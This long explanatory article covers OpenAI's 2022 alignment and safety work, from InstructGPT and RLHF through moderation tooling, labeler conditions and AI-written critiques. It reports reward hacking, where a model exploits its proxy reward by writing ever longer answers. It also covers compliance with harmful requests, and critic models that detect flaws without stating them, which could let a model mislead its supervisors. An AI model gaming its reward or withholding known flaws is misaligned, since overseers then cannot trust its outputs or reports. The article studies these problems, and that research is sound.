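# OpenAI's blog in 2022, from InstructGPT to ChatGPT

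## OpenAI in January 2022 and the InstructGPT models

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company. At the start of 2022, developers knew it mainly for GPT-3, a large language model. Such a model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. The biggest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Outside developers used the model only through the API, a paid interface that OpenAI had opened in June 2020. They sent it text and got back a continuation.

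OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the blog post that introduced the InstructGPT models, addressed the problem that a likely continuation of a request is often a poor answer to it. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. On a web page, the original request could easily belong to a list of exercises, so more exercises are a plausible continuation. Developers worked around this with careful prompts, for instance by placing a few worked examples before the real request. OpenAI built InstructGPT to respond to the request directly, and described the work as alignment, which means making an AI system act as people intend, including intentions they do not spell out.

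OpenAI's main posts on models and safety that year were:

- 27 January: InstructGPT
- March: lessons from the misuse of its language models
- April: DALL·E 2, an image generator
- June: principles for releasing language models, and a study of AI-written critiques
- August: the Moderation endpoint, a free content classifier, and a plan for alignment research
- September: Whisper, a speech recogniser
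- 30 November: ChatGPT

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second predicts people will rank highly. Researchers had already used RLHF for simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries, and OpenAI now applied it to almost anything its customers typed.

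The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test of how well they recognised and handled sensitive material. These labelers began by writing good answers to about 13,000 prompts. They had made up some of the prompts themselves, and the rest came from customers who had tried an early InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with the API. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3, or trained it further, on this smaller set of answers to produce the supervised model. After one pass through the data, the model got worse at predicting labelers' answers it had not seen, but people liked its own answers better with more passes.

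For 33,000 prompts, labelers next ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. From these comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Each ranking has a loss, and training lowers the average over all rankings:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

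Here $K$ is the number of answers in the ranking, and the sum runs over all the pairs they form. In each pair, $s_w$ is the reward model's score for the answer the labeler preferred and $s_l$ is its score for the other answer. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. For example, if one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the reward model gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being the labeler's choice. If the labeler did choose it, the comparison adds 0.31 to the sum. If the labeler chose the other one, it adds 1.31. Training shifts the scores to reduce the sum. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, because the sum depends only on the differences between scores.

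Comparisons from the same ranking are very similar, so the reward model overfitted within one pass when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together. They also kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters, even for training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, because reward models of that size could be unstable.

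The last stage used 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. The supervised model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model in small steps towards answers with higher scores. The full objective has two more terms:

$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\big]$$

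Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $r_\theta$ the reward model's score. The $\beta$ term penalizes differences from the supervised model. $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is its probability under the supervised model. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as it was under the supervised model, the penalty is $\beta \times \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. The penalty was meant to keep the language model from producing strange texts that the reward model happens to score highly.

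The term with $\gamma$ addresses a different problem. After PPO alone, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call such a decline an "alignment tax", and they worried that it would give people a reason to prefer unaligned models. To reduce it, they mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text and kept rewarding the model for predicting it. This made the declines smaller on every test, and the model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. It still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, on translation and on the second version of SQuAD. Increasing $\beta$ instead cut the reward sharply and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

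Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took relatively little computing. The final stage for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. OpenAI concluded that so little training can teach a model few new abilities and mostly "unlocks" ones that GPT-3 already had.

### What the tests measured

The main evidence comes from labelers who compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. To improve GPT-3's results, two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best examples to put before each request, and OpenAI used the best set. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large.

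Those prompts favoured InstructGPT because customers had written them for an early InstructGPT model, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were much the same. A more serious concern is that the model was trained on the preferences of the same people who judged it. A separate group of labelers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This rules out overfitting to the original 40 labelers, but the second group came from the same two vendors, so its ratings are weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

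InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, but the gains were uneven. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, GPT-3 invented facts in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. The gains were weaker on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues first wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but changed this to "more often" in the version for the NeurIPS conference. The small InstructGPT model, whose answers people had preferred to those of the larger GPT-3, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size.

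InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt told the models to be respectful, but no less without that instruction. It showed no improvement on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, and the instruction to be respectful raised its measured bias. It also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It hedged even on easy questions, and the researchers suspected this was because they had told labelers to reward humility and the reward model had learned to do the same.

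### The models that customers used

These results come from earlier versions of the models that had just become the default on the API, although the post of 27 January reads as though they describe the deployed models. OpenAI explained in a footnote that the deployed models were trained with the same human feedback data and a "similar but slightly different training method", which it said it would describe in a later publication.

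OpenAI gave the details in a documentation page called "Model index for researchers", which it has since taken down and which survives in an archive. The index listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, the largest InstructGPT models on the API, under a method called FeedME. That is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It has no PPO stage: human ratings decide which answers the model imitates, and no optimisation against a reward model follows. The index listed PPO with a reward model only for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT. Scale AI's later description agrees: supervised fine-tuning for davinci-002, true RLHF for davinci-003. (The name has since become a trap. The model on OpenAI's *davinci-002* page today is a base model with no instruction training at all.)

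"Slightly different" understated the gap, because the missing stage was reinforcement learning, which gives RLHF its name. The wording misled careful readers. A widely read LessWrong essay blamed RLHF for the narrow range of text-davinci-002's answers, until a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, acknowledged that the model had never gone through the paper's RLHF. The 85% and the other figures remain valid for the research models, but they are weaker evidence about the models customers were using in January 2022.

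### Whose intentions, and for what purpose

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labelers the model learned from were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that more than 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came mostly from API customers. For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. The labelers saw only the text of a prompt and had to guess what the customer wanted.

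Even within this small group, two labelers agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. OpenAI collected only one opinion on most comparisons, so it could not tell a careless label from a real disagreement about values. The researchers noted that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority. They suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values, and doubted that any single model could satisfy everyone. In the paper, "aligned" means aligned to a specific group for a specific use, and the evidence supports the claim well in that sense.

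The other difficulty is how the model handles harmful requests. During training, labelers put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because Ouyang and colleagues said these were what they really cared about. The training taught InstructGPT to comply, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The researchers called this perhaps their models' greatest limitation. They left refusals to later work because the same toxic paragraph can hurt someone in a chat window and help an engineer train a filter. In the meantime OpenAI relied on reviewing customers' applications, filtering outputs and monitoring use. It would soon also cite developers' preference for InstructGPT as a sign that safety and usefulness can go together, though a developer with bad intentions could prefer the model because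 it follows harmful instructions.

### When a model optimises the reward too hard

RLHF trains a model to score highly on a reward model, which only approximates the labelers' judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as that gap widens. Collecting human judgments at every step would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

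The gold score rose, peaked and fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. The researchers measured how far the model had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average of the same log ratio that appears in InstructGPT's drift penalty. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, two formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

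In best-of-$n$, the simpler way to use a reward model, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in InstructGPT's objective). The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak comes at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and choosing from more than that lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then found that it held up to $n$ = 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve after the fact.

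Larger proxy reward models lowered $\beta$ smoothly, so the damage came later. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Larger language models were no more prone to the damage, and one with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues trace most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data. The proxy may learn to reward length, and the language model will then write longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. The researchers had seen InstructGPT-style models do this.

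InstructGPT's drift penalty is meant to limit this kind of over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did so only by halting the model sooner, much as ending the training early would have. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Gathering fresh labels and retraining the reward model several times during training looked more promising. Under simplifying assumptions, $k$ rounds add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, or about $1.4\beta d$ for four rounds.

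*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit these methods, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out.

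The gold judge in the experiment was a reward model, so the curves show the effect of imitating a judge badly but not the effect of the judge's own errors. Human labelers can prefer an answer that only looks right, and this problem grows as tasks become too hard for them to check. OpenAI turned to AI-written critiques in June for this reason.

### Following intent in the Model Spec of 2026

Human intent is still central for OpenAI, but the company now defines the idea in the Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, says the company wants models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and to use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports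 that the foundation of the new version is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI defines as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". The other four values are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

OpenAI's Model Spec now explicitly addresses two gaps from 2022. InstructGPT's labelers guessed a customer's purpose from a single prompt, while a new passage in the Spec covers using earlier conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what a person wants. The Spec also replaces InstructGPT's simple compliance with a chain of command in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

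The chain of command determines whose instructions take priority, but it does less to resolve the older question of whose values the boundaries should reflect, because OpenAI writes them. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, defended this arrangement. It said that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and one the company does not want models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions at a very broad level. This is a reasonable argument for obedience within limits, but someone still has to set those limits.

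Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the new version was close to the old one in philosophy and practice, and that most of its line edits were improvements. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't show a model or a reader what to do when considerations conflict. InstructGPT's labelers faced such a conflict whenever a customer asked for something harmful, and their instructions resolved it one way for training and the opposite way for the test.

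## Rules and filters for deployed language models, March to August

InstructGPT complied with harmful requests, so OpenAI had to limit misuse by other means. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published on 3 March, described how these efforts had gone since the API opened.

### What OpenAI learned from misuse

OpenAI released systems in steps and used what it learned from each release in the next, a policy it called iterative deployment. Before a release, it analysed the risks, partly through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It then gave access to a small group, as it had with GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and tried out new kinds of use with a few customers. As use grew, it checked customers' applications and capped how much text they could generate and how fast. After safety incidents and major launches, it reviewed what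 had happened.

By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3. It had designed its rules and detection tools around the dangers its researchers predicted, such as misleading political content and malware written with Codex, its code-writing model. But people also used GPT-3 to write spam for dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not foreseen such uses or not expected so many of them. It didn't say how many of the actors misused GPT-3 in each way, or how many users it had in total. It could also report only the misuse it detected. People who run covert influence operations try to look like ordinary customers, so OpenAI may have missed more of them than of the spammers.

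As an early safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because people in past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. When it tested longer outputs with a small number of customers, it found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

The company also admitted that it had filtered toxic text from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have for a product, because it had first thought of the model as an internal research project. It also acknowledged being slow to act on some misuse that its policies did not clearly cover.

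OpenAI argued that safety work often makes a product more valuable, and pointed to developers' preference for InstructGPT. Rate limits, which OpenAI had introduced to combat spam, also helped customers control their spending. In the post, OpenAI acknowledged two exceptions. More powerful systems will often take longer to evaluate and align, which delays profits. A product can also be good for its user but bad for everyone else. For example, automated copywriting helps the people who publish the copy but may fill the internet with poor text. OpenAI promised to invest in safety even where it conflicts with commercial value, but did not say how it would decide such cases.

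### The joint recommendations of June

Three months later OpenAI tried to turn this experience into guidance for the industry. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), published on 2 June, was a joint statement with Cohere and AI21 Labs, two other companies that developed large language models. It has three headings:

- Prohibit misuse: providers should publish rules against harms such as spam and fraud, and forbid high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics. They should enforce the rules, for example with rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of applications before launch.
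- Mitigate unintentional harm: providers should evaluate their models thoroughly, reduce bias in the training text and use methods such as learning from human feedback. They should document the weaknesses that remain.
- Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders: providers should build diverse teams, publish what they learn about safety and misuse, and treat everyone who works on the models with respect, including the people who review outputs.

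Anthropic, Google and Microsoft gave supportive statements. So did John Bansemer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, and Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Liang praised the effort as a "first step" but wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society involved, because "the legitimacy of the process" matters as well as the result.

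Liang was referring to a proposal made two weeks earlier in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). They objected to each developer setting its release policy alone and proposed a review board with members from universities, companies and civil society. A researcher who wanted access to a model would submit a short proposal, at least three reviewers would assess it, and the board would recommend an answer. Norms would develop from many such decisions. The plan covered access for research but not commercial products. The developer would still make the final decision, but everyone could see when it overruled the board.

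The June recommendations had even less force. They call for "comprehensive model evaluation" without saying which tests a model should pass or what result should stop a release. They ask providers to enforce rules against users, but include no outside audit or other way to hold providers to the recommendations. In March 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* that it had stopped reviewing applications before launch. It said better automated monitoring had made this possible, which may well be true. The change didn't violate the recommendations, which listed approval before launch only as one of the measures that enforcement "may include".

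### The people who labeled toxic text

Under the third heading, providers were to hold their vendors to "well-specified standards", for example by making sure that labelers can opt out of a task. On 18 January 2023 TIME published an investigation into work that OpenAI had commissioned before it agreed to this. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that from November 2021 about three dozen workers in Kenya, employed by the San Francisco outsourcing company Sama, labeled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that the labels contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT.

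The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama disputed much of this. It said the target was 70 passages, the pay was $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, and therapists were available at any time. It said the $12.50 also covered costs such as infrastructure and team leaders' salaries.

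Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022 and delivered its last labels in March, eight months early. Sama said this was because OpenAI, in a separate pilot, had asked for images in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never meant to collect images of child sexual abuse. But four workers said managers had told them the reason was an earlier TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook.

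OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said its "previous understanding" was that workers had access to individual counselling and could refuse any task without penalty. The work ended about three months before the June recommendations, so OpenAI did not break an existing promise. But its reply suggests that it had relied on its vendor's assurances, which the recommendations do not require a provider to check.

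### How OpenAI built the Moderation endpoint

The recommendations listed content filtering as one way to enforce usage rules. On 10 August, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, a free filter for developers that detects text that is sexual, hateful or violent, or that promotes self-harm. At first, developers could use it only on content from OpenAI's API.

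*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains how the classifier was built. The team began with a taxonomy of five broad categories (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment) and added three severe subcategories (sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence). The classifier is a small GPT model with a separate output for each of the eight. OpenAI held back the harassment category at launch because it needed more work. The taxonomy also describes what the classifier should let through, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to criticise it. Racist role-play fits the hateful category, but none of the eight covers the medical spam that had surprised OpenAI.

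The hardest part was finding examples to train the classifier on. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so labelers reading prompts at random would go through about 250,000 to find 100. This rarity also made the labelers' work hard to check, because someone who marked every prompt as free of self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time. OpenAI's auditors therefore looked at samples that labelers had marked as undesired or that the classifier had rated as probably undesired. Markov and colleagues also reported that counsellors vetted labelers before they joined, and that labelers could opt out at any time.

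To find rare content faster, the researchers used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. It scored a large batch of real traffic, and labelers then received a mixture of:

- samples picked at random, to keep the data representative
- samples with high scores, which were likely to be undesired
- samples with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain

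In a test with three rounds of about 2,000 samples each, about 40% of the samples chosen this way contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. The share was at least ten times higher in every category, with the largest increase, 22-fold, for hateful threats. That figure is uncertain because only 0.03% of the random samples, or about two in 6,000, contained hateful threats. The increase for sexual content, from 1.49% to 25.53%, is based on far more examples.

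When there were too few real examples to get started, the researchers used GPT-3 to write some. A template might specify a forum post about self-harm, with a teenage narrator and a few spelling mistakes, and the researchers varied these details at random. When they added a large set of unchecked synthetic texts, twice the size of the labeled data, the classifier got worse.

Synthetic text also helped with a serious error. Early versions of the classifier labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. The classifier could learn from these pairs that neither an insult nor the name of a group is hateful by itself.

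OpenAI used average precision to measure the effect of adding synthetic examples to a content classifier's training data. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are undesired, and recall is the share of undesired texts that the classifier flags. Lowering the flagging threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones raised the score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

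A second technique addressed the difference between public datasets, often made of short posts, and the much longer prompts that OpenAI received. One part of the network, $f_z$, turns a text into a list of features. Another part, the critic $f_d$, turns those features into a single number, and training pushes the critic's average for public texts, $D_s$, as far as possible from its average for real traffic, $D_t$:

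$$L_d = \left|\,E_{x\sim D_s} f_d(f_z(x)) - E_{x\sim D_t} f_d(f_z(x))\,\right|$$

The classifier meanwhile learns to keep both its ordinary classification error and this gap small, with a weight of 0.01 on the gap. If the critic cannot separate the two sources, the features depend less on where a text came from, and lessons from public data should carry over. The method needs samples of real traffic but no labels for them. Markov and colleagues compared average precision on real traffic with and without it:

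| Training data | Hateful content | Hateful content, with critic | Self-harm | Self-harm, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public texts | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.063 | 0.281 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic texts | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.086 | 0.296 |
| Plus 60,000 labeled texts from real traffic | 0.843 | 0.818 | 0.621 | 0.632 |

Labeled real traffic made the largest difference. The synthetic examples helped less broadly than the rise to 0.551 suggests, because adding them with the critic in place slightly lowered the score on hateful content. Average precision measures how well the classifier detects hate overall, not how often it still flags harmless phrases about black women. The researchers said they could not fully remove such bias. The word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could still raise the sexual score.

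OpenAI also compared its classifier with Perspective, a comment filter from Google's Jigsaw unit. OpenAI's classifier did better on OpenAI's test data and Perspective did better on most of Jigsaw's, as one would expect when the companies define the categories differently. On two outside collections of hate speech, OpenAI's classifier scored higher than Perspective, with 0.65 against 0.60 on tweets and 0.91 against 0.88 on posts from a white supremacist forum. Only about 5% of the classifier's training samples were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested it on those languages.

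### The moderation service today

OpenAI later worked on the language problem in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), which introduced a classifier based on GPT-4o that also reads images. In a test of 40 languages, the new model improved on the previous one in 98% of them, and by 42% overall. By then developers were also using the service on content from other companies' systems. ElevenLabs, for example, used it to scan the output of its audio models.

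The service is still free. OpenAI's current guide for developers lists 13 categories, including harassment and advice on committing illicit acts. Developers can now request scores together with a model's answer, but the scores do not block anything. OpenAI tells developers to treat them as signals, because even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. A separate classifier, open only to approved organisations, checks images for child sexual abuse material.

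### Misuse statistics and threat reports

In March 2022 OpenAI hoped to share statistics on safety incidents that year, and it did publish some related figures. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported in May that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. In the moderation paper, OpenAI reported that 3.4% of randomly chosen API samples contained undesired content. These figures don't show how many people misused the language models or what they were trying to do.

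OpenAI has described misuse in more detail since early 2024, when it began publishing threat reports built around case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams and several covert influence operations. In August, OpenAI banned accounts tied to romance and investment fraud in the Cambodian city of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The case studies show how people misuse a model, but not how common each kind of misuse is.

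OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. One of the outlets that ran the articles, however, had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. This is a single case, but it counts against OpenAI's suspicion in 2022 that short posts might be the greater danger.

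### From voluntary practice to law

The European Union's AI Act has made several of the June 2022 practices compulsory. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models have had to document their models' capabilities and limits for the businesses that build on them. If a model is classified as posing systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate and adversarially test it, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

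The Act supplies much of what the joint recommendations lacked. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has the capabilities that bring it under the stricter duties. The AI Office can evaluate models itself, and the European Commission can fine providers. The Act also bans systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation. This ban is narrower than the 2022 recommendation against classifying people by protected characteristics, which would also cover a model that infers these from someone's writing. The Act's duties for general-purpose models set no standards for the pay or counselling of the people who label toxic text.

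## AI-written critiques and the plan for alignment research, June to August

The human judgments behind RLHF become less reliable as tasks get harder. Most people can judge a short summary, but few could find every bug in a large program or every factual error in a long essay. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge without help. OpenAI published an experiment on it in June 2022, and in August released a plan for alignment research that depended on it.

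### How the critique model worked

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (13 June 2022) introduced a model that writes critiques, short statements of a flaw in an answer. The approach depends on a critique being easier to check than the whole answer. A reviewer might need hours to find a bug in a program but only a minute to confirm one that someone else has pointed out.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) tested this on summaries that cover one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The researchers first trained a model to imitate these summaries. Labelers then read the model's own summaries, marked whether each had a flaw, described the flaw and wrote a better version. In a later round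 they also judged how helpful the model's critiques were. A single model learned all these tasks by imitating the labelers, without reinforcement learning.

One of the texts is a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself. It ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve", a character in the video game Minecraft. The question is about the setting, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention the setting is a video game. The refined answer changes the setting to "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft" and is otherwise unchanged.

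The researchers used one model both to write answers and to critique them because a critic that shares everything the answering model has learned should be able to recognise any mistake that the answering model could.

### What the critiques helped people find

In the main test, labelers listed all the flaws they could find in a summary. For each question, three labelers worked alone and three saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model rated them. The summaries came from the model, from people trying to summarise well, and from people who planted a subtle flaw.

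Labelers found about 50% more flaws when they saw the critiques. The share of the model's summaries they found fault with rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The number of minor flaws they found increased the most, especially omissions, but they also found more major and critical ones.

Labelers might have listed more flaws because they were accepting false critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they used. The researchers could check this using the planted flaws, because the people who wrote those summaries knew what was wrong with them. Labelers found the planted flaw 45 ± 5% of the time with critiques and 27 ± 5% without. The writers also judged every other flaw that labelers reported in their summaries. They accepted 71% of these reports from labelers who had seen critiques and 73% from those who had not, so the critiques barely reduced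 accuracy.

The main limitation is that the task was easy. People could judge one of these summaries in about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues warned that the results might not carry over to the harder tasks that scalable oversight is meant for. They also measured how many flaws people found, whereas RLHF learns from people's choices between answers. They had first tried an experiment based on such choices but found it harder to work with. Labelers agreed about which critique was more helpful around 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed about answers, which is weak support for the assumption that critiques are easier to judge.

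OpenAI moved to a harder task in June 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to find errors in ChatGPT's code. OpenAI reported that reviewers preferred critiques from people using CriticGPT over those from people working alone more than 60% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did by itself. These results were better evidence that the method works on tasks that experts find difficult, but the gain was modest.

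### Flaws the models detected but did not state

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different capability. Labelers found no flaw in more than 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% for the weakest. Although their summaries were harder to fault, the more capable models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work. They could also use critiques to improve their summaries, which the weakest models could not. But revising with a critique worked better than revising without one only when the model first chose the best of several critiques. Writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best may have worked better still.

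The researchers also wanted to know whether a model's critiques reveal every problem it can detect. They compared three abilities:

- Generating: the model writes one summary.
- Discriminating: the model writes two summaries and keeps the one it rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- Critiquing: the model writes two summaries and a critique of each. A person judges how serious each critique is, and the researchers keep the summary with the milder one.

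Labelers then compared the summary that was kept with an ordinary one. If the model chooses among $N$ summaries and a tie counts as half a win, even a perfect choice can win at most

$$1 - \frac{1}{2N}$$

of these comparisons. For two summaries the limit is 75%, because half the time the ordinary summary is already the better of the two and the result is a tie.

The models could often tell which summary was worse without producing a critique that showed a person why, and this gap between discriminating and critiquing did not shrink as models became more capable. Among artificial tasks with known answers, discriminating also did better on a logic puzzle, but critiquing did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

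The gap matters because a critic can only help people with the problems it states. A model trying to mislead its supervisors might also detect flaws and not report them, and OpenAI called closing the gap an important priority. But the gap could also arise without deception, since a model might recognise the writing style of a labeler who makes many mistakes and rate the summary as flawed without having found any particular flaw to state.

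### The plan of August 2022

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published on 24 August, set out how the company hoped to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The plan had three parts:

1. Train AI systems with human feedback.
2. Train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems.
3. Train AI systems to do alignment research.

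InstructGPT, which had taken about 20,000 hours of human feedback, was the main example of the first part of the plan. OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough for AGI, because a model could learn to give its evaluators the answers they want to hear.

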